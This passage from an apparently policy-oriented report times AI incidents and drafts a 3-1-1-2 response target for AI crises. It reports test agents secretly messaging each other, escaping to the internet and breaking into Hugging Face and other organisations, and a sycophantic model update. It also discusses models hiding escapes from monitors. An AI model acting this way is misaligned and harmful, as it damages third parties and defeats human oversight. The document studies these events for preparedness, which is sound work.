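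- In September 2025, Anthropic found hackers, who it believes worked for the Chinese state, using its coding tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers.
- In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.
- From April 2026, models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of three organisations.

The table includes two dates besides the six milestones, because victims and the public were often told after the decision to act.

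| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Espionage campaign, 2025 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Anthropic's test models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 24 April | Not public | 12 May | April (day not public) |
| Detection | 27 April | Mid-September | Late May | 23 July |
| Notification | Not public | Not public | Not public, but after 5 July | Not public |
| Convening | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
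| Decision | 27 April | Not public | 19 July | 23 July |
| Action taking effect | 27–29 April | Over about ten days | From 19 July | 23 July |
| Victims told | Not applicable | During those ten days | 20–21 July | 27 July |
| Full or first public account | 2 May | 13 November | 21 July | 30 July |
| Longest known interval | Detection, 3 days | Detection to publication, about 59 days | Notification, about 7 weeks | Detection, 84–113 days |

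Neither company gives the date its decision-makers met. Where detection and decision fall on the same day, any meeting must have happened that day too.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Counting from the release, OpenAI detected the problem in 3 days, decided to act the same day and fully withdrew the update within 5 days.

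Those times look good partly because they are measured from the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had already felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against good results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Users in the trial had the update before 24 April, but OpenAI hasn't published the date they got it.

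The main failure was therefore the decision to release the update. OpenAI had a warning before the update reached most users, but it chose to release anyway and recorded that choice. A short decision latency would not reveal this mistake. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such warnings, even when the measurements look good.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may have stayed active for most of that time, so a single date for the response would be misleading.

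The date the hackers started isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company was slow to notice them. The detection interval could be the longest of all. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them, but this is weak evidence of a long campaign, because at the peak Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second.

The longest delay with known dates was the roughly 59 days between detection and telling the public. This didn't hold up the bans or the warnings to victims, and early publicity might have helped the hackers cover their tracks. But Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how people could misuse other companies' models too, so other developers could have used an earlier warning to search their own records. Anthropic lists victims and authorities among those it contacted during the investigation, but not other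 developers.

### What one team at OpenAI saw in May

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent left an unauthorised message for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage. The incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board or see why the messages mattered. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests that same day.

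The time to that alert depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Start of the clock | Days to the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|
| First unauthorised message, 12 May | 68 |
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | 54 |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | 14 |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 8 |

All four results exceed a 7-day limit, but they suggest different faults. The 8-day result points to slow security monitoring. The 68-day result includes the weeks when part of the company already knew something was wrong.

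Under the definition used for outbreaks, detection dates from May, when the team presumably recorded what it saw, rather than from the alert. If the team did so between 26 and 31 May, detection took 14 to 19 days. The warning then took 49 to 54 days to reach people who could act on it, assuming they learned of it through the July investigation. Most of the delay was therefore in passing the warning on within a single company.

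Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include centralising its incident response. This fits the problem, because with better alerts alone, the people handling the July outage still wouldn't have learned what was observed in May.

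Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means 13 to 15 July, it detected the intrusion 2 to 4 days after the first commands on its servers, taking at most half as long as OpenAI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

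Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's public notice. In the meantime, the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Some notifications came later still. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave no start date for the incident. In an update a week later, it said it was still finding accounts on other services that its models had used, and was notifying those services. An incident can therefore have many notification dates, and using only the first leaves out how long the last victims waited.

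### Three months in unread transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Staff began on Thursday 23 July, found signs that models had reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

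The earliest incidents dated from April, so detection took between 84 and 113 days, depending on the exact date. The decision took less than a day. The delay was in detection, even though Anthropic already had transcripts recording what the models did. In one incident, the model's written reasoning identified the target as a real system. Like the unread antivirus log in the invented online shop, the transcripts were useful only once somebody looked at them. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

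The affected organisations depended entirely on Anthropic for a warning. It began notifying them on Monday 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third on 30 July. The three-day delay made little difference because three months had already passed, but waiting over a weekend could give an intruder who was still active time to do more damage.

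OpenAI's announcement also shortened Anthropic's detection time. Anthropic started its review two days later. If OpenAI had understood and published its team's observations in early June, Anthropic might have found its first incidents weeks sooner. That is speculative, because OpenAI might not have published anything before its agents had harmed another company.

### The European Commission's questions

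The Commission knew of both companies' incidents no later than July, when they became public. On 2 August it gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The report came 36 days after OpenAI's announcement and 24 days after the Commission gained its powers.

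*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. Both dates could be right if the Commission wrote to the companies more than once. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient.

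The European Commission convened a special session of its scientific panel on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. But the panel advises the Commission, and the first information requests had already gone out, so the 80 days aren't a convening interval in the usual sense.

On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission took at most 36 days to send its first request for information, but it will take at least 138 to decide whether to open formal investigations. Anyone comparing regulators' response times would have to specify which decision they were timing.

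The longest interval here was the time taken to decide, but it is a poor guide to how fast the Commission would act in an emergency. The companies had already stopped the dangerous tests, and the Commission was considering a legal case that could end in a fine. It also faces a dispute over whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The duty to report applies to models on the market, and the main model in OpenAI's case was never on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

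Outsiders also can't check how quickly companies report to the Commission. OpenAI reported a separate incident from spring 2026, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### A warning that went no further

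Gomez and colleagues describe an allegation that OpenAI's internal systems flagged a ChatGPT user's violent conversations and that the company didn't alert the authorities. The user later carried out a school shooting.

If the allegation is correct, detection came before anyone was hurt, and the delay was entirely in notifying the police. They never received a warning, so they couldn't decide how to respond. OpenAI held the early evidence, and Gomez and colleagues found that developers hold it in most types of AI incident.

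An average of completed notification intervals would leave this case out, because its interval never ended. It should count as a failure, like a laboratory result still missing after the deadline. Otherwise a company that reports a warning late would score worse than one that never reports it.

Whether OpenAI should have called the police is harder to judge, because many people write violent things to a chatbot and never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would invade their privacy and overwhelm the police. To judge the company's threshold fairly, an outsider would need to know how many other users its systems had flagged for similar conversations, how many of those it reported, and what happened afterwards.

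### What these dates are worth

Four incidents at two companies can't show how long AI incidents usually take. Only three have a known detection interval, and of those only the GPT-4o update met a 7-day limit. Even if those three were a random sample, the formula used earlier for outbreak scores would give a range of 6% to 79% for the share of incidents detected within a week.

The sample includes only incidents that developers found and published dates for, so it isn't random. It leaves out incidents that nobody has found or that companies have kept quiet, so the true delays could be much longer. Two incidents from 2025 and two from 2026 are also too few to show whether developers are getting faster, particularly since the incidents were so different.

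The companies also chose which dates to publish. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of the Hugging Face incident. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour rather than when managers learned of the warning. When Anthropic published its account, it was still discussing an outside review with METR.

In all four incidents, the developer itself decided to stop its models or accounts, so the dates are very weak evidence of how long a government would take to order a company to stop.

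Many people who work on AI incidents nevertheless believe that late detection is common. The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference held in London on 4 December 2025, included a closed session on serious incidents with 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from governments, AI companies and universities. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the report on the session by its organisers, The Future Society, lists "Incidents are detected too late" as one of its main findings.

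The finding is based on the experts' discussion, and the report gives no measured delays. It describes incidents as coming to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The Future Society says its findings had notable support among the experts but don't represent a consensus. In the four incidents here, the developers instead found the problems in their own systems, sometimes with help from users or another company's announcement. These incidents come from developers' own accounts, which naturally cover problems that developers found, so they don't contradict the Roundtable.

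The Future Society also warns that responding to serious incidents after detecting them may not work, however early the detection. Some AI harms build up very quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour for the chatbot Grok. At that rate, a day's delay would allow about 160,000 more such images of people who hadn't consented.

The OpenAI incident supports this warning only in part. The agents shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, ran commands on its servers the next day, and had spread across several of its clusters by 12 July. A 7-day limit for detection would have been useless at that stage. But OpenAI's team had noticed the first signs about six weeks before the break-in, which left plenty of time to stop the tests.

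## Drafting and testing a timeliness target for AI crises

A target for AI crises needs its own numbers, but most proposals for AI crisis preparedness call for speed without giving any.

### What the proposals say about speed

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, worried employees at the developer could have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. They also recommend an emergency unit, triggers for activating response plans, and regular drills. They call the threats time-sensitive,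 but their recommendations include no time limits.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nguyen's 2025 explainer for The Future Society distinguishes incidents, emergencies and crises. An incident is limited and recoverable, an emergency needs immediate national or even international intervention, and a crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders. Nguyen defines crisis preparedness as the capacity to stop hazards, incidents and emergencies from becoming a crisis, and to limit the harm if they do. Speed matters a great deal under this definition, but "immediate" sets no time limit against which to measure a government's response.

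In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should save time by drafting agreements before they need them. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down chemicals called HFCs. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree on it. Wilkinson and colleagues expect both improvisation and forums that work by consensus to be too slow in an AI crisis, but they don't say how long would be too long.

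Other work describes obstacles that would delay a decision. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's concrete mechanisms for preventing and warning of AI emergencies as still under development. The Future Society points out that "reporting is not response", since the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

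No published proposal seems to set numerical limits for the whole path from hazard to response, but two give numbers for part of it. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if appropriate, but the paper's outline gives no time limit for this step. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would not have covered the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

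*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) offers a timetable as an early-stage idea for others to criticise. The developer preserves evidence in the first 6 hours, and independent evaluators check its account by hour 24. Officials decide what to do between hours 24 and 48, and public communication becomes a priority by hour 72. Xiyue describes these periods as shifts in emphasis, so missing one wouldn't count as a failure. The timetable also starts only once somebody has noticed the incident, so it doesn't cover detection.

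### An illustrative target: 3-1-1-2

The target below is invented to show how to build one. It allows 3 days for detection, 1 for notification, 1 for a decision and 2 for early actions.

The target covers four kinds of event that could do severe harm before anyone can confirm the damage. Three are the triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose for immediate escalation: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The fourth is a cyberattack that AI agents spread without a person directing each step. A credible warning counts even if it later proves false, because somebody still had to decide how to respond. Standing conditions, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, need tolerance monitoring instead.

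| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first act that fits one of the four event types | Anyone first records it | 3 days | The developer |
| Notification | That first record | A report reaches the government's duty officer | 24 hours | Whoever made the record |
| Decision | That report | An official with legal power records a decision | 24 hours | A named minister or agency head |
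| Early actions | That decision | The last applicable action meets its requirement | 48 hours | The lead agency |

The decision interval starts when the duty officer receives the report, even if only a minister can act on it. Starting it at that point gives the minister a reason to be easy to reach. It also means the interval can be longer than decision latency, which officials should record as well. As in exercises, a recorded decision to wait counts as a decision.

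The early actions can follow the seven in 7-1-7 fairly closely:

| 7-1-7 action | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Start an investigation | Secure the logs, the model version and the full sequence of prompts and outputs |
| Make a first risk assessment | Write an assessment that separates observations from guesses and records disagreements |
| Confirm the cause in a laboratory | Get a first finding from a technical evaluator outside the company |
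| Start treatment in health facilities | Warn and help organisations that the event has already harmed |
| Start countermeasures in communities | Pause or restrict the model, and cut off the servers and passwords it is using |
| Start communication about the risk | Tell the public whether access has stopped, who is investigating and when to expect news |
| Establish a coordination mechanism | Name a lead agency and open the agreed channels to other developers and governments |

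The first three and several details of the public message come from Xiyue's timetable. The evaluator can report an incomplete finding, for example that the model's behaviour looks like evasion but nobody has managed to reproduce it. If a final answer were required, the evaluator would usually be the reason the target was missed, as laboratories often are in outbreaks. Staff should secure the logs before the decision, since this doesn't need a minister's approval.

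The target also needs a rule for events that start again. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people lift containment too early, they face the same threat again, much as OpenAI did when it resumed its tests in July 2026. Officials should therefore change a pass on the target to a failure if the same event resumes within 30 days.

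### Deriving the limits from the hazard

A time budget is the longest a response can take before a growing hazard passes a size that people have agreed to tolerate. If the hazard doubles every D days, the budget is

T = D × log2(G)

where G is the tolerable size divided by the size when the clock starts, and log2(G) is the number of doublings between the two. The budget has to cover everything up to the action taking effect.

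WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that didn't involve AI, is a fast example. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House. Growing from one computer to 200,000 in a day takes 17.6 doublings, or one every 82 minutes. The other two hazards in the table are invented.

| Hazard | Size when the clock starts | Tolerable size | Doubling time | Time budget |
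|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that spreads like WannaCry | 100 computers | 10,000 computers | 82 minutes | 9 hours |
| AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers | 10 copies | 160 copies | 2 days | 8 days |
| Growing harm to chatbot users | 200,000 users | 300,000 users | 4 months | 10 weeks |

The 3-1-1-2 target adds up to 7 days, which fits the self-copying agent with a day to spare. It is much too slow for the WannaCry-like attack and needlessly strict for the chatbot harm.

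Errors in the doubling time matter more than disagreements about how much harm is tolerable. If officials accept 20,000 infected computers instead of 10,000, they gain only 82 minutes. If WannaCry began on 100 computers at once, its doubling time was 2.2 hours, and the time budget for the 10,000 limit becomes about 14.5 hours. Nobody will know the doubling time well early in a real event, so officials should use the shortest plausible one.

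The formula doesn't suit a hazard that happens in one step, such as the theft of a model's weights. The time allowed for responding is then the time until the thief can use the weights or pass them on, which may be a few hours.

### Deriving the limits from what institutions achieve

The hazard gives a total for the target but doesn't show how to divide it. Past performance and existing rules can help with that.

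| Interval | Limit | Faster or similar | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | OpenAI found the GPT-4o fault in 3 days | Anthropic took at least 84 days to find its test models' break-ins |
| Notification | 24 hours | NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours | SB 53 usually allows 15 days |
| Decision | 24 hours | US nuclear plants must classify an emergency within 15 minutes | WHO's committee first met on COVID-19 after 22 days |
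| Early actions | 48 hours | OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in about 2 days | The EU's AI Act gives national authorities 7 days to take measures |

The decision limit has the weakest basis. Published accounts of AI exercises give no decision times, and the companies in the recent incidents were deciding about their own models. A government that wants to adopt the target should first run several drills and set the limit near its faster decision times.

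Unlike the detection limit in 7-1-7, this one is much stricter than recent performance, so most developers would probably fail it at first. Allowing 10 days for detection would make the whole target 14 days. By then the self-copying agent would have 128 times as many copies as it started with, compared with about 11 times after 7 days. The stricter limit is therefore worth keeping, provided that missing it leads to a review and not a fine.

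### When the hazard is faster than the institutions

The WannaCry-like attack allows 9 hours, but notification and decision alone could take 48 hours. Urging ministers to hurry won't close a gap that large, but officials can authorise some actions in advance or try to get the warning earlier.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic stops like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, for accidents in which interacting AI systems run faster than people can oversee them. For an AI system that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers escalation that officials deliberately authorise. This would start with isolating particular systems and, in the worst case, could extend to shutting down power supplies, with catastrophic side effects.

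This division is hard to apply during the first hour, when nobody may know whether the system is hostile or faulty. It would be easier to decide by the cost of the action. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the extra harm from waiting for a decision if it is real, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose waiting would cause $100 million of harm. If pausing one model on a false alarm costs $2 million, an automatic pause makes sense when more than 2% of alarms are real. About 98% of alarms would have to be real to justify automatically cutting off a region's electricity, if doing so on a false alarm costs $5 billion. Governments should therefore authorise cheap, reversible actions in advance and let people decide whether to take drastic ones.

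Pre-authorised actions should still be timed, recording how long the automatic stop took to work and how long an official then took to confirm or lift it. Without a time limit on that review, a false alarm could keep a hospital's software switched off all weekend. Chatham House wants judicial limits and strict transparency rules for emergency powers that start automatically under set conditions, and a deadline for review would be a natural part of these safeguards.

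Preparation can also speed up the slower decisions. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and suggests strengthening food and medicine supplies and backup power. For example, a minister can decide sooner if she knows that hospitals can run for a week without the network.

Earlier warning works well for slower hazards. If the self-copying agent is found at 80 copies, it will reach 160 in 2 days, but the last three intervals allow 4 days in total. Finding it at 20 copies leaves 6 days, which is enough.

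For the WannaCry-like attack, the warning would have to come before the attack began, because detecting even the first infected computer would leave only 18 hours before the attack reached 10,000 computers. Such a warning existed for WannaCry, which exploited a software weakness that people already knew about. For AI, Ortega's definition of an incident could provide one. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no such threat, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would be reportable. If a test showed that a model could find weaknesses its developer had said it couldn't, the clock would start before anyone had used the model in an attack.

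### Testing the target

Unannounced drills can test the notification and decision intervals, as long as they include false alarms and count only acceptable decisions. A government that passes four drills in a year can fairly say that its system works, but not that it is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it would meet the limits at least 90% of the time, it would have to pass 29 independent drills in a row (0.9²⁹ is just under 5%), which would take almost two and a half years of monthly drills.

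Drills don't test detection, since the organisers send the warning. Officials can test it by scoring past incidents against a draft target. Both of the 2026 break-ins would have failed the detection limit. Outsiders couldn't score the other intervals, because the dates of any reports to governments aren't public. Finding such gaps is a good reason to score past incidents before adopting a target.

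Gomez and colleagues also varied details of their ten incidents, such as the number of countries affected and the data available from developers, to find where the outcome changed. The same method would suit a timeliness target. If moving a milestone's uncertain date by a few hours turns a failure into a pass, the definition of that milestone needs revising.

An auditor needs access to developers' logs to check the dates. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The hotline would provide another check. If an employee called it on Monday and the company dated detection to Thursday, the auditor would know which logs to read.

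Even a response time can be sensitive, which makes publication difficult. A government that announces it noticed a theft of model weights after two hours reveals to the thief how good its monitoring is. Xiyue suggests that officials should justify secrecy by a specific risk and review it later. For the target, this could mean publishing each event's four intervals after 90 days unless a named official gives the auditor a written reason for delay. The auditor would see every date and review each reason every year.

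The government should always publish the total number of events, including the secret ones. Suppose it has 10 events in a year, of which 6 publicly passed, 1 publicly failed and 3 are secret. Readers can then tell that its pass rate is between 60% and 90%. If it left out the secret events, it could report a pass rate of 86% (6 of 7).

### Objections to the target

AI crises may be too rare and too different from each other for a score to mean anything. People also disagree on what to count. Gomez and colleagues cite a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses and whether AI has to be the direct cause of the harm. A target can still be useful without a meaningful score, because one missed limit is enough to start a review, and near misses and drills provide more cases to learn from.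 But for many years, nobody should use the scores to rank countries or companies.

A time limit could also encourage rash decisions. Xiyue warns that developers will face commercial and political pressure to settle on an explanation too soon, and a 24-hour limit would add to that pressure. Officials may have to decide before they know who is responsible, as in the RAND exercise about hijacked vehicles and robots.

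Slow decisions can also cause rash action. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. The target also lets officials decide to wait, and someone other than the decision-maker should judge the quality of the decision afterwards. These safeguards would help, but an official with an hour left may still choose the option that is easiest to defend. The review should therefore look closely at decisions made just before the limit.

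The hardest objection to answer is that a dangerous model may hide what it is doing. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests, and that outside checks on developers' results are limited. An escape that a model conceals is not counted in the score, so a developer with poor monitoring could score better than one that finds its failures.

Developers can reduce this problem by not relying on tests alone. Victims, cloud companies and employees may notice something that an evaluation missed, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI. Auditors can also plant harmless examples of bad behaviour in the logs without telling the monitoring team. If the team finds 14 of 20 within 3 days, its detection rate is roughly 70%. That rate covers only the kinds of behaviour the auditors thought to plant, and a capable model may find others, so a government that meets the target shouldn't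 conclude that no model has escaped.

Finally, a single set of limits can't suit both an attack that spreads in minutes and a harm that grows over years. This is correct, and the case for one simple target is weaker for AI than for outbreaks. The budgets in the examples above run from 9 hours to 10 weeks. The milestones and owners can stay the same while the limits vary:

| Time budget | Approach |
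|---|---|
| Less than 2 days | Automatic or pre-authorised action, then a prompt review by an official |
| 2 days to a month | Limits that fit within the budget, such as 3-1-1-2 for a budget of 8 days |
| More than a month | Tolerance monitoring, with a decision due soon after a breach |

Varying the limits would let an official who is running late game the target by moving an event to a slower group. Governments should assign types of event to groups in advance and treat an unfamiliar event as fast until somebody shows otherwise. The auditor should also check for reclassified events, as with ambulance calls.
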